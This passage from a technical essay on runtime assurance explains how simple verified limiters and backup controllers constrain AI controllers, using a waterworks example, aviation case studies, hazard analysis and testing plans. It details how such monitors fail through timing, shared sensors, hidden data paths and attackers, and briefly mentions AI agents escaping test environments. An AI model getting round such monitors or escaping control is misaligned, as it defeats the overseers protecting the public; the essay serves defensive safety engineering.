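2. From a safe state, every monitored run of the AI leaves the system safe, with either M or G true. In other words, whenever M fails, the backup can still recover.
3. From any state where G holds, the backup keeps the system safe however long it runs.

In symbols, with Γ for the assumptions about the starting state:

```
1.  Γ ⊢ S ∧ (M ∨ G)
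2.  S ⊢ [monitored α] (S ∧ (M ∨ G))
3.  G ⊢ [β*] S

Therefore:  Γ ⊢ [((?M; monitored α) ∪ (?¬M; β))*] S
```

⊢ means that the right side follows from the left, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". Square brackets mean "after every possible run of", a question mark indicates a check, ∪ is a choice between two courses of action, and an asterisk means any number of repetitions. The last line therefore means that the system stays safe however many times it checks M and gives control to the AI or the backup depending on the result.

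No sequence of turns by the AI can make the system unsafe, because each turn leaves the system either in a state where the AI can safely take another turn or in one the backup can handle. If the backup takes over, condition 3 keeps the system safe.

The AI appears only in condition 2, which concerns what the process can do between checks. The proof can treat the AI as a black box, ignoring how it chooses its commands, but it still needs a bound on the AI's effects. An AI that could fill a tank instantly would defeat any monitor that checked the level every few minutes. In their example of a vehicle that must stop short of a wall, Slagel and colleagues assume nothing about the AI except a maximum acceleration.

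### A tank that must not overflow

In an invented example, an AI controller fills a storage tank that spills if the water level goes above 5.0 metres. The inlet pump can raise the level by at most 0.02 metres a minute. The limiter checks the level every 5 minutes, and the inlet valve takes 10 minutes to close.

In the worst case, the level is just below the limiter's threshold at one check, so the AI keeps control for another 5 minutes. The limiter then orders the valve to close, which takes 10 more. To be cautious, the engineer assumes that the water keeps rising at the full rate until the valve is completely shut. The threshold must therefore be:

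5.0 − 0.02 × (5 + 10) = 4.7 metres

In the NASA rule's terms, S is a level no higher than 5.0 metres, M is a level below 4.7 metres, and G is a level no higher than 4.8 metres with a working valve. If the level is just under 4.7 metres at one check, it can be just under 4.8 metres at the next, and the valve then stops the water just in time to keep it from exceeding 5.0 metres. The proof covers every possible filling pattern, including one that an attacker chose.

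It applies only when its assumptions hold, though, and small errors in them are enough to flood the floor. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the threshold at 4.7.

| Case | Highest true level at which the limiter does not act | Level at the next check | Level when the valve has closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 4.7 m | 4.8 m | 5.0 m |
| Valve takes 20 minutes | 4.7 m | 4.8 m | 5.2 m |
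| Sensor reads 0.1 m low | 4.8 m | 4.9 m | 5.1 m |
| Larger pump, 0.03 m a minute | 4.7 m | 4.85 m | 5.15 m |

A technician can check all these assumptions without examining the AI's software. She can time the valve against full flow, compare the sensor with a measuring stick, and calculate the fastest possible rise from the pump's capacity and the tank's area. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) separate proving that the checks are frequent enough from proving that the system can recover in the time left. They show how software can generate both proofs automatically, which helps when a system has many valves and modes.

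In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues applied the NASA rule to three drone operations and found similar requirements. In one, an AI flies a drone inside a circular area surrounded by a warning band, where the backup turns the drone back. The band must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can fly between checks plus twice its largest turning radius. For a drone that can fly 50 metres a second, with checks every 2 seconds and a largest turning radius of 200 metres, the band must be at least 500 metres wide. In another operation, one drone follows a second. The researchers discovered a limit on the time between checks for this operation only when they tried to complete the proof, which is a good reason to attempt a proof even when a system's designers are sure of their numbers.

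Chlorine is harder for the limiter to control than the tank, because the AI controller can order a sudden jump in the dose. At the lowest flow, the large pump at full output gives 12 milligrams per litre, far above the harmful level of 5. If the pump reaches full output within seconds and the limiter checks once a minute, up to a minute's worth of overdosed water is already in the pipe when the backup controller takes over, and the backup can't remove that chlorine by adjusting the pump.

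The works could hold treated water in a tank until a probe has cleared it, or fit the pump with a device that limits how fast its output can increase. If output could rise by at most 20 grams an hour each minute, the concentration would rise by at most 0.2 milligrams per litre each minute at the lowest flow. With a check every minute and 2 minutes for the backup to take effect, the limiter would have to act at 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 4.4 milligrams per litre. This assumes a steady flow; a sudden drop in flow also concentrates the chlorine, so the engineer needs a bound on such drops too.

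A proof of this kind shows that the limiter is adequate when it works as designed. It does not cover a jammed valve or a failed probe, so the claim also allows the limiter one failure in 100 demands, and the owner needs enough tests of the real equipment to support that figure. The limiter also may not be independent of the controller, even if a diagram shows it as a separate box. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a simplex arrangement does not by itself justify a safety integrity level, and that the safety case must examine shared sensors, power, processors and timing, any of which could lead to a common-cause failure.

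### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration, built on a Boeing research platform, that tested the architecture with an AI the engineers knew to be faulty. Collins Aerospace led the work with partners at two universities and a research institute. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the runway centreline, and a controller steered by that estimate. The protective system had to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it unnecessarily.

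Three monitors estimated the same distance by conventional means. The preferred one calculated it from GPS velocity. Another used edge and pattern detection to find the painted centreline, and the third used acceleration measurements if the other two were unavailable. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. A separate contingency manager then commanded normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where the aircraft was and where it would come to rest if it braked. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, so the aircraft did not have to halt at every doubtful reading.

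The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software matched the specifications. To simulate dangerous behaviour, they trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, when the light was different. They also trained one on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases a monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

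This is useful evidence that such a system can catch a real kind of AI fault, because unfamiliar light can cause errors in a camera-based network. But the team introduced the fault deliberately, and the results are a few before-and-after runs with no estimate of how often the protection would fail. Cofer also asks in the slides whether engineers can make the monitors and the backup simpler to verify than the AI. This system already has three position estimates, a selector and a contingency manager, which make it much more complicated than a float in a tank.

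Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, worked on monitors for Boeing's taxiing network, which they treated as a black box. They recommend that a monitor predict trouble early enough for the fallback to act. They also suggest that it might be better to base the monitor on information such as the weather and the time of day than on the camera images the network uses. In their example, the aircraft can recover from a short patch of skid marks, but a long one could lead it off the runway, so the monitor should hand over to manual control when the marks continue. Their monitors learn such patterns from simulated runs. This makes them easier to produce than hand-written rules, but an assessor then needs evidence about a second learned component.

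### When the backup is untrusted too

The original simplex architecture needs a backup controller that has been proved safe, and proving this can be difficult for a fast or complicated process. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement by checking plans instead of controllers.

At each step, the AI proposes a command. The backup then extends this command into a full plan that ends in a state where the system can stay safely indefinitely. A trusted decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the equipment carries out its first command and the module stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the equipment continues the plan stored at an earlier step.

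Suppose the tank's level is 4.65 metres and the AI proposes to keep filling for 5 minutes. The backup's plan is to fill for 5 minutes, then close the valve and leave it closed. The level would peak at 4.95 metres, so the decision module accepts the proposal. Five minutes later the level is 4.75 metres and the AI proposes another 5 minutes of filling. The level would then peak at 5.05 metres, so the module rejects the proposal and follows the stored plan, which closes the valve now. The level peaks at 4.95 metres, as predicted.

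Mehmood and colleagues proved that the system stays safe whatever the AI and the backup propose, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the decision module accepts only safe plans. They tested this on simulated groups of F-16 fighters steered by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. The neural networks alone caused a collision, but with the decision module, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

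The safety claim now depends on the decision module and the accuracy of its model of the process. The method also needs a safe way to end every plan. Closing a valve is enough to stop a tank from overflowing, but no fixed chlorine dose stays safe as the river changes. A waterworks would probably do better with a conventional backup controller whose behaviour its staff know.

*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designs backup controllers that return the system to its normal region within a set deadline, without letting it leave the safe region on the way. At the works, the deadline would limit how long the backup could leave the water underdosed. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) proposes switching according to whether a verified recovery mode can still be reached. This method needs an accurate model only of the recovery mode, which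 is likely to be easier to obtain than a model of everything the AI might do.

### Needless handovers and the return of control

A cautious limiter is easy to build and annoying to live with. To allow for both a valve that takes 20 minutes and a sensor that reads 0.1 metres low, the tank's threshold would have to drop to 4.4 metres:

5.0 − 0.02 × (5 + 20) − 0.1 = 4.4 metres

If the AI normally keeps the tank at 4.5 metres to save on pumping at peak prices, the limiter would intervene every day for no reason. The owner would lose the benefit of the AI, and the staff might be tempted to disable the limiter. It is often better to fix the valve and calibrate the sensor, because reducing delay and uncertainty lets the AI use a wider range of water levels without reducing safety.

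Designers can also calculate the threshold from current conditions instead of always assuming the worst. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a precise calculation during operation can overload a small computer, while a fixed threshold calculated in advance is very conservative. Its method does the demanding calculations beforehand and adjusts the threshold as conditions change. In three runs with a robot, the backup intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within the permitted metre of its path. These runs show that the method can work on a real machine, but three are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

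Once the backup has control, someone or something must decide when to return it to the AI. In the follow-up to their first paper, Slagel and colleagues require that the monitor's condition hold again before the backup returns control. Otherwise, the limiter would hand control to the AI in a state where the AI isn't allowed to have it. An engineer would normally leave a gap between the thresholds for taking and returning control. If the tank's limiter takes over at 4.7 metres and returns control at 4.69, control could pass back and forth repeatedly. Returning it at 4.4 metres avoids this.

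Slagel and colleagues also give a rule for proving that at least one possible run brings the system back to the point of return, which is weaker than proving that every run does. The difference hardly matters for safety, because the backup can keep control, but it might matter for a service that relies on the AI's better performance.

The bigger danger in an automatic return is that the AI may still be faulty when the water level is safe. If a fault makes the waterworks' AI controller overdose and the limiter gives control back to it every hour, the limiter will face 24 dangerous demands a day, while the safety claim allows for one in 10,000 hours. If the limiter fails on one demand in 100, and the failures are independent, it has about a 21 per cent chance of failing at least once on the first day. In the taxiing demonstration, a fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled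 the training data before the aircraft resumed after a slow or halt command. The waterworks can be stricter because its backup controller can run for weeks. After a handover, it should keep the backup in charge until an engineer has found out what happened.

### Why put the trust in the simple part?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the fullest argument for this way of building systems. They explain that confidence in traditional safety engineering comes from near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. Nobody has that understanding of a large neural network, whose developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment. They therefore recommend that designers trust the AI as little as possible and rely on "guards", conventional components simple enough to understand.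 The waterworks' limiter is a guard in this sense.

They contrast this with trying to make the AI itself trustworthy through better training, analysis and testing. They accept that both approaches have merit and that real systems fall somewhere between them, but they reserve the term "assuredly guarded" for systems whose guards use no AI. An unmanned aircraft confined to a block of airspace qualifies, because ordinary navigation equipment can detect when it reaches the boundary and ordinary guidance can turn it round.

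The main difficulty is that a guard may itself depend on AI for information. In a self-driving car, a guard can easily check that a planned manoeuvre avoids every object on a list, but AI perception usually produces that list. If the list leaves out a pedestrian, the guard will approve a plan that would hit her. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other labels, so it never correctly predicted her path.

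A guard without AI avoids this problem but has much less information about the scene. Automatic emergency braking can respond to an obstacle ahead without identifying it, but the American Automobile Association found in tests that current systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby also make the case for such crude guards. They argue that a car has only a few possible responses in the last second, mainly braking and swerving, however the accident began, so the guard may not need to identify the cause of the danger. This argument is persuasive if the guard detects the danger in time and seldom brakes for harmless objects.

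Some researchers therefore use AI in the safety limiter itself and try to check it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a neural network that estimates the uncertainty of each runway feature it detects. A monitor adapted from GPS then tests whether the features are consistent with one another. This could catch a single bad detection, but the uncertainty estimates come from the same network that the monitor is supposed to check. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the simplex idea to perception and lets the learned and safety parts cooperate. This could reduce needless fallbacks, but it could also let errors in the learned part spread to the safety part.

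Bloomfield and Rushby would keep a conventional guard as the last resort and put AI-based protection in front of it. Nuclear plants have similar layers of protection. The control system runs the reactor, a limitation system steps in if the reactor strays too far, and a simple, highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. The limitation system makes disruptive shutdowns rarer, but the safety case doesn't depend on it. In a car, an AI-based safety system could change lanes early to avoid an obstacle, so that the crude emergency brake behind it would seldom have to act.

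Designers can sometimes avoid the perception problem by changing the system's task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on a dedicated track or rails instead of a shared road. The waterworks already avoids the problem because a probe can measure the chlorine directly, and the limiter can compare the reading with a numerical limit without AI. The problem is harder to avoid at a level crossing that uses AI and a camera to look for obstructions. Metal detectors buried in the road could find a stalled car without AI, but they would miss a pedestrian.

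## Finding the assumptions that can fail

The proof for the storage tank held only while the valve closed in 10 minutes and the sensor read correctly. Those assumptions were easy to find because the engineer had to put numbers on them. A safety case for a whole system also rests on assumptions that appear in no equation, for example, that the night operator will understand an alarm. An assumption register is a table that lists each assumption, how it could fail, how anyone would notice, and the evidence that it holds. The waterworks' register might start like this.

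| Assumption | How it could fail | How anyone would notice | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | Nobody thought of the bypass | An incident, here or at another works | Two separate hazard analyses; other works' incident records |
| The AI controller and the limiter fail independently | Both read the same chlorine probe | A technician disturbs the probe and both go wrong | Wiring traced on site; fault tests on the assembled system |
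| Sensors and data are sound | A fouled probe reads low | A second probe or a hand sample disagrees | Calibration records; regular hand samples |
| The AI controller can only set the dose | A forgotten connection reaches the limiter's settings | The limiter logs a change that no engineer made | A list of every connection; attempts to use the blocked ones |
| People can take over in time | The alarm comes late, or staff misread it | Only a drill or an emergency would reveal it | Timed drills, including at night |
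| The surroundings stay as assumed | Another company's software changes the flow; an attacker gets in | Readings leave the range stated in the claim | Agreements with neighbouring operators; security tests |

The third column shows where the owner needs the strongest evidence in advance. A second probe can reveal a failed one the same day, but if the staff have forgotten how to dose by hand, nobody may find out until they have to do it.

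A register of assumptions is harder to write for a learned component because, as Ruchkin explains in *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, engineers struggle to understand and formalise the assumptions behind black-box learning. At the works, the temperature, flow and turbidity might each stay within the range of the training data, even though the data never included water that was cold, slow and very dirty at the same time. An engineer who checks the three ranges separately would miss this.

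### Searching for missing hazards

Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into components, asks how each could fail, and combines the answers. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that this works if components operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together. The method fails when systems have feedback loops or indirect interactions, and software has made both common.

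The Mars Polar Lander was a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors in the legs detected touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The software requirements did not mention this known behaviour. Although the sensors, software and engines all worked as designed, the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

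System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for anticipating accidents of this kind. It treats safety as a problem of control and looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, whether or not anything has failed. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) sets out four steps, which the waterworks could follow like this.

**1. Define the purpose.** The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them. At the works, the losses are harm to people who drink the water and interruption of the supply, so the hazards include too little chlorine and no water, as well as too much chlorine. In a chemical reactor exercise, Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* similarly lists both releasing a toxic chemical and being unable to make the product as hazards.

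**2. Draw the control structure.** The control structure is a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. The AI controller commands the pump and gets readings from the flow meter and chlorine probe. The limiter decides which controller's commands reach the pump. The operators can switch the AI controller off, and the maintenance crew opens and closes the bypass. The diagram shows that no feedback runs from the bypass valve to either controller or to the operators.

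**3. Identify unsafe control actions.** The team takes each command in turn and asks about four ways it could be dangerous. For the limiter's command to hand dosing to the backup controller, the answers might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | At the waterworks |
|---|---|
| The limiter does not give it | The AI controller keeps control while the chlorine rises to a harmful level |
| The limiter gives it in the wrong circumstances | The backup controller is out of service for repairs, so nothing doses the water |
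| The timing or order is wrong | The handover comes after overdosed water has left the works |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The limiter returns control while the AI controller is still faulty |

**4. Identify loss scenarios.** The team asks why each unsafe action might happen. A controller acts on what Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) calls a process model, an internal picture of the process built from feedback and other information. The AI controller's process model includes the assumption that all the metered water passes the dosing point. When the crew opens the bypass, this assumption becomes false, and no signal corrects the model. A switch on the valve that triggers a handover would solve the problem. The second row of the table leads to another new requirement, that the AI controller may run only while the backup controller is ready. A search for faulty components could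 easily have missed both problems, because opening a valve and taking a backup out of service for repairs are ordinary maintenance.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. This claim is promising but not settled, because Leveson developed the method and the handbook refers readers to presentations at its own workshops for details of the comparisons. The quality of the scenarios also depends on the people who write them. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal version of the fourth step that is more repeatable and often catches previously unknown flaws, but it has more steps and rules and takes longer to teach.

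No method can prove that a hazard list is complete, but two teams working separately can roughly estimate how much they have missed by comparing their lists. Suppose each finds 20 scenarios and 16 appear on both lists. Each team has found 80 per cent of what the other found, which suggests there are about 25 scenarios in total, of which the two teams together have found 24. If only 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total rises to about 50, with 18 still to find. If the teams have similar training, these estimates are likely to be too low, because the teams will tend to overlook the same things.

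### What a shared sensor costs

The waterworks' safety case multiplies one dangerous demand per 10,000 hours by one limiter failure per 100 demands. Suppose that 5 per cent of dangerous demands come from a chlorine probe that reads low, and that the limiter uses the same probe. On those demands the limiter always fails. On the other 95 per cent it still fails one time in 100:

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

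The limiter's probability of failure on demand rises from 1 per cent to 5.95 per cent. The frequency of overdoses rises from one in 114 years to one in about 19 years, and the chance of at least one overdose over thirty years rises from about 23 per cent to about 79 per cent.

An owner might respond by buying a better limiter. The next table gives the average time between overdoses for the original limiter and for one that fails a tenth as often when the shared fault is absent.

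| Dangerous demands that also disable the limiter | Limiter otherwise fails 1 time in 100 | Limiter otherwise fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 114 years | 1,142 years |
| 1 per cent | 57 years | 104 years |
| 5 per cent | 19 years | 22 years |
| 10 per cent | 10 years | 11 years |

With 5 per cent shared, the better limiter adds only three years. A second probe would help far more, provided it doesn't foul in the same way as the first. The original design has no margin, so any sharing makes it miss the target. Even with the better limiter, the shared portion has to stay below about 0.9 per cent to meet the target.

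Ordinary testing can miss this problem. If a technician feeds simulated readings straight into the limiter, the limiter may pass hundreds of tests because none of them involves the probe. To find the problem, she would have to put the real probe in a solution that makes it read low and observe the AI controller and the limiter together.

A failure can also disable the safeguard against it, through a shared dependency that may not be obvious. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft batteries whose cells, according to their manufacturer, would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to clear the smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system.

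### The same software in both computers

On 28 August 2023, the main and backup computers in a British air traffic control system both failed within about 20 seconds. The system processed flight plans for NATS, the company that manages most of the air traffic over the United Kingdom. It did not use machine learning, but it is a clear example of two protections with the same weakness.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. To find where the aircraft would leave British airspace, the software rejected two candidate points that were not in the airline's original plan, then selected one with the code DVL. The code referred to Deauville in France along the route, but to Devil's Lake in North Dakota in the original plan. The software therefore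 calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it. The main computer disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers, and the backup did the same after receiving the same plan.

The two computers had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but their hardware and software were identical because the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware failures. An assessor who asked which faults the backup covered, and not only whether there was one, would have found that a single software fault could disable both computers.

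The system had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without meeting this problem. NATS found that six attributes of the plan had to occur together, and that the test programme did not include this combination because it was extremely difficult to predict. NATS had specified how the software should handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer left that logic out of the program. The independent panel expected both the manufacturer and NATS to check that the code met the specification, and thought the system should have set the troublesome plan aside. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether the fault affected one plan or many, so stopping was the safest option. That is a reasonable argument for stopping the first computer, but a weaker one for giving the second computer the same plan. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this.

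Stopping protected the aircraft, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. But staff entering flight plans by hand could process only about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 in a typical busy hour. NATS had to restrict flights, and the failure affected over 700,000 passengers and others. The panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

A water company should treat the capacity of its backup controller as an assumption that can fail. If the controller could manage only a small part of the normal flow, the water would stay safe to drink after every handover, but the town would run short. The best evidence comes from running the waterworks on the backup controller for a week in summer and another in winter.

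### One bad sensor and an assumed pilot

At the waterworks, a faulty probe can cause an overdose and also hide it from the staff who might stop it. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved a similar connection between a sensor and the people expected to intervene. An automatic function, again without machine learning, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that its angle to the airflow was too steep. The Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), lists the function's reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor.

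*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes two crashes in which that sensor was wrong. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The function pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered nearly every push before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the two sensors differed by about 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

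Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, act at once, and follow a memorised procedure. It tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail surface that the function controls. The tests did not include the sensor fault that could cause the movement, so pilots did not experience the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the same fault set off. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and this rating determined how strict the safety requirements for the function were.

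In service, pilots had to deal with everything at once. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew met the same fault, eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Even so, the NTSB found that the responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions. Those assumptions were consistent with official guidance, which shows that even assumptions that match a regulator's guidance need testing. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the guidance included an expectation that pilots would respond within three seconds.

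The sensor fault caused the danger and also made it harder for the pilots to understand. At the waterworks, a sensor fault could instead go unnoticed. If the shared probe reads low, the operators' screens show the same low reading, and no alarm sounds while overdosed water leaves the works. Staff might discover the overdose only from a hand sample, so if they take one every four hours, it could last that long.

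An operator may not have enough time to respond even if the alarm works. Suppose the limiter fails, the alarm sounds at 4.4 milligrams per litre, and the chlorine rises by 0.2 a minute. It reaches the harmful level of 5 in 3 minutes. The backup controller needs 2 minutes to take effect, so the operator has 1 minute to notice the alarm, decide that it is real and order the handover. Holding treated water in a tank before release would give the operator more time, as well as helping the limiter.

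The waterworks' calculation sensibly assumes operators won't catch an overdose. But the waterworks still relies on them to switch to the backup controller when somebody opens the bypass, and to run the plant if both controllers fail. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need in an outage. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output by other means, including their own senses and separate instruments.

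Outside help may also arrive late. In the air traffic failure, the engineer who had to restart the system took an hour and a half to reach the site. Staff did not contact the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted.

A useful drill therefore starts with the fault rather than its simplest symptom. The trainer makes a probe give false readings without telling the shift what has happened, lets every resulting alarm sound, and times how long the staff take to make the water safe. During the exercise, the backup controller should dose the real water while the AI controller is connected to a simulator.

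### Actions nobody listed

The claim for the waterworks allows the AI controller to set the dose and do nothing else. But software can take actions its users do not know about, as in an example from Leveson and Thomas. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software, as designed, switched to a missile in a better position and fired that one, which was live.

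An inspector looking for such actions has to trace where the AI controller's output is used, as well as how the controller is wired. Suppose the controller sends its dose history to a program that orders chlorine. If the program treats a week of low doses as a fall in demand, it may order too little, and the works could run out when the river turns dirty. Or suppose the limiter takes its flow reading from a value the AI controller has already smoothed. The controller then influences the limiter that is supposed to constrain it, even though it has no permission to change the limiter's settings. Neither case requires the kind of break-in that AI agents made when they left their test environments in 2026.

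The register should therefore list every recipient of the AI controller's output and what each does with it. To test the list, an engineer can have the backup controller run the works, then disconnect the AI controller's output or replace it with absurd values and see what else changes.

### Other automated systems

A safety case for one works usually makes assumptions about conditions outside it, but other companies are automating too, and their systems can change those conditions. Suppose an electricity-saving program at the river intake slows the pumps when power is expensive, and the flow through the works drops from 400 to 100 cubic metres an hour within a minute. The chlorine pump was delivering 800 grams an hour, which gave 2 milligrams per litre. Until something reduces the dose, the water will contain a harmful 8 milligrams per litre, even though the pumping and dosing programs have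 both worked as intended.

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND simulation of a similar interaction on a larger scale, in an electricity grid. The simulation adapted an existing model in which some operators generate electricity and others buy it for consumers. The score for the whole grid was roughly the benefit of the electricity used, minus the cost of generating it and a large penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand.

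At each turn the model picked one operator at random, who could change how much to generate or use. The chance of choosing an option grew with its payoff:

chance of choosing an option ∝ e^(T × payoff)

A high value of T makes the best option very likely, but a poor one is always possible. Operators with AI could choose any option, while those without it could choose only options close to their current one. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each type, and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 turns.

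With three AI users of each type, the grid quickly reached a score near the maximum and stayed fairly steady. With six or more of each type, it improved faster at first, but more and more runs later dropped towards a much worse state. In the researchers' reproduction of the original model, that state scored around −4.5 million, compared with a best score near zero, and no run that settled there recovered.

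In the simulation, an operator with the full range of options occasionally made a very large mistake. The next operator to act might be of the wrong type to correct it, have too narrow a range, or make another mistake. Operators without AI could make only small mistakes, which others could easily correct. This mechanism is simpler than the one RAND describes, which is confusion among the operators without AI.

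The result supports only limited conclusions about AI, because the simulated operators with AI contained no trained model, just more options and the same small chance of choosing badly. The researchers also tried making AI users faster, less likely to lose their connection, or more likely to pick the best option, and none of these changes caused the decline. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, they could not fully reproduce the original model's results, and the model has no overloaded lines or failing substations. The result is good evidence that a safe component can become a problem when many others like it are present, but a grid company cannot use it to determine how many AI systems are too many.

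The simulation does suggest a remedy. When the researchers restricted AI users to options near their current one, the grid settled at a score of about −970,000. This avoided the worst state but was well below the average of about −15,000 with only one or three AI users of each type. At the waterworks, the equivalent would be a limit on how fast the intake program may change the flow, agreed with the company that runs the program. The owner can then test the AI controller and the limiter at that limit, and ask the company for warning before it changes its software.

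### Attackers

An attacker who can reach both the AI controller and the limiter can also invalidate the calculation by making them fail together on the first attempt. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to bypass safety measures. They add that training a model often requires collecting plant data in one place, which can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack.

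The rate of deliberate attacks cannot be estimated from past failures, because the attacker chooses when to act. The register should state what an attacker would have to control to cause an overdose. If one stolen password is enough to change both the AI controller and the limiter, the works has only one protection against attack, however rarely its components fail. A physical write-protect switch on the limiter would prevent a remote attacker from changing it, even with the password.

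## Testing the system before it controls anything

A test programme should expose the AI controller to difficult conditions while its mistakes can do no harm. The waterworks can do this in five stages, each closer to the real plant than the last. Before each stage, the owner should decide which result will stop the programme, because a supplier with a deadline can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result after seeing it.

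| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data: the AI controller reads old measurements and its doses go to a file | Wrong doses in conditions the works has already met | How the water would have responded to those doses | It sets a harmful dose |
| Simulation: it doses a computer model of the works | Unstable control, and its behaviour in conditions too dangerous to create | The effect of anything the model leaves out | It produces a dangerous demand, or the simulator disagrees with the plant |
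| Real controllers connected to a simulated plant | Late messages, wrong wiring, mistaken units, a limiter that does not act | Wear and fouling in the real pipes, valves and pump | The limiter misses a demand it should catch |
| Shadow operation: it reads live data but controls nothing | Its proposals for today's river, with today's sensor faults | How the plant would have responded to its doses | It proposes a harmful dose |
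| Limited trial: a person approves each dose | How real water responds to its doses | How it would perform without the person | The water leaves the predicted range, or staff approve a dose they should refuse |

The project can continue after a stop. The safety claim allows the AI controller one dangerous demand per 10,000 hours, so a single one does not prove that the controller is unfit. Engineers should find the cause, correct it, and go back to the earliest stage that the correction affects.

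### Choosing tests from the hazard list

Each scenario in the hazard analysis can become a test with a starting state, an event and a required response. For example, the AI controller is allowed to run only while the backup controller is ready. To test this, a technician switches off the backup and checks that the AI controller will not start. To test the bypass scenario, an engineer makes the simulator divert half the water at the lowest flow. The backup must take over before the chlorine reaches 5 milligrams per litre.

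Combinations of conditions are harder to cover. If six conditions, such as temperature, flow and turbidity, can each be low, normal or high, there are 729 combinations. At a minute each, a simulator can run them all in about 12 hours. With ten conditions at five levels each, testing every combination would take more than 18 years. Engineers can instead choose tests so that every pair of settings occurs at least once, which takes only about a dozen tests for the six conditions. These tests find faults that need two conditions together, but they could easily have missed the British air traffic failure, which needed six attributes of a flight plan to coincide.

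Software can also search for conditions that cause failures. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann tested neural networks that steer an unmanned aircraft along a runway using camera images. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so they could not test every condition. Their software built a statistical model of the conditions in which the system performed well, and chose each new test by how much it would improve that model. At the works, a similar search would spend most of its runs near the boundary between safe and harmful doses instead of repeatedly confirming that the AI controller can handle mild weather.

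### How a good average hides a rare hazard

Suppose a supplier offers two AI controllers and tests both on 10,000 hours of records. For ten of those hours, the river was cold, slow and very dirty at the same time.

| | Hours | Wrong doses, controller A | Wrong doses, controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary water | 9,990 | 50, all harmless | 200, all harmless |
| Cold, slow and very dirty water | 10 | 10, all harmful | 0 |
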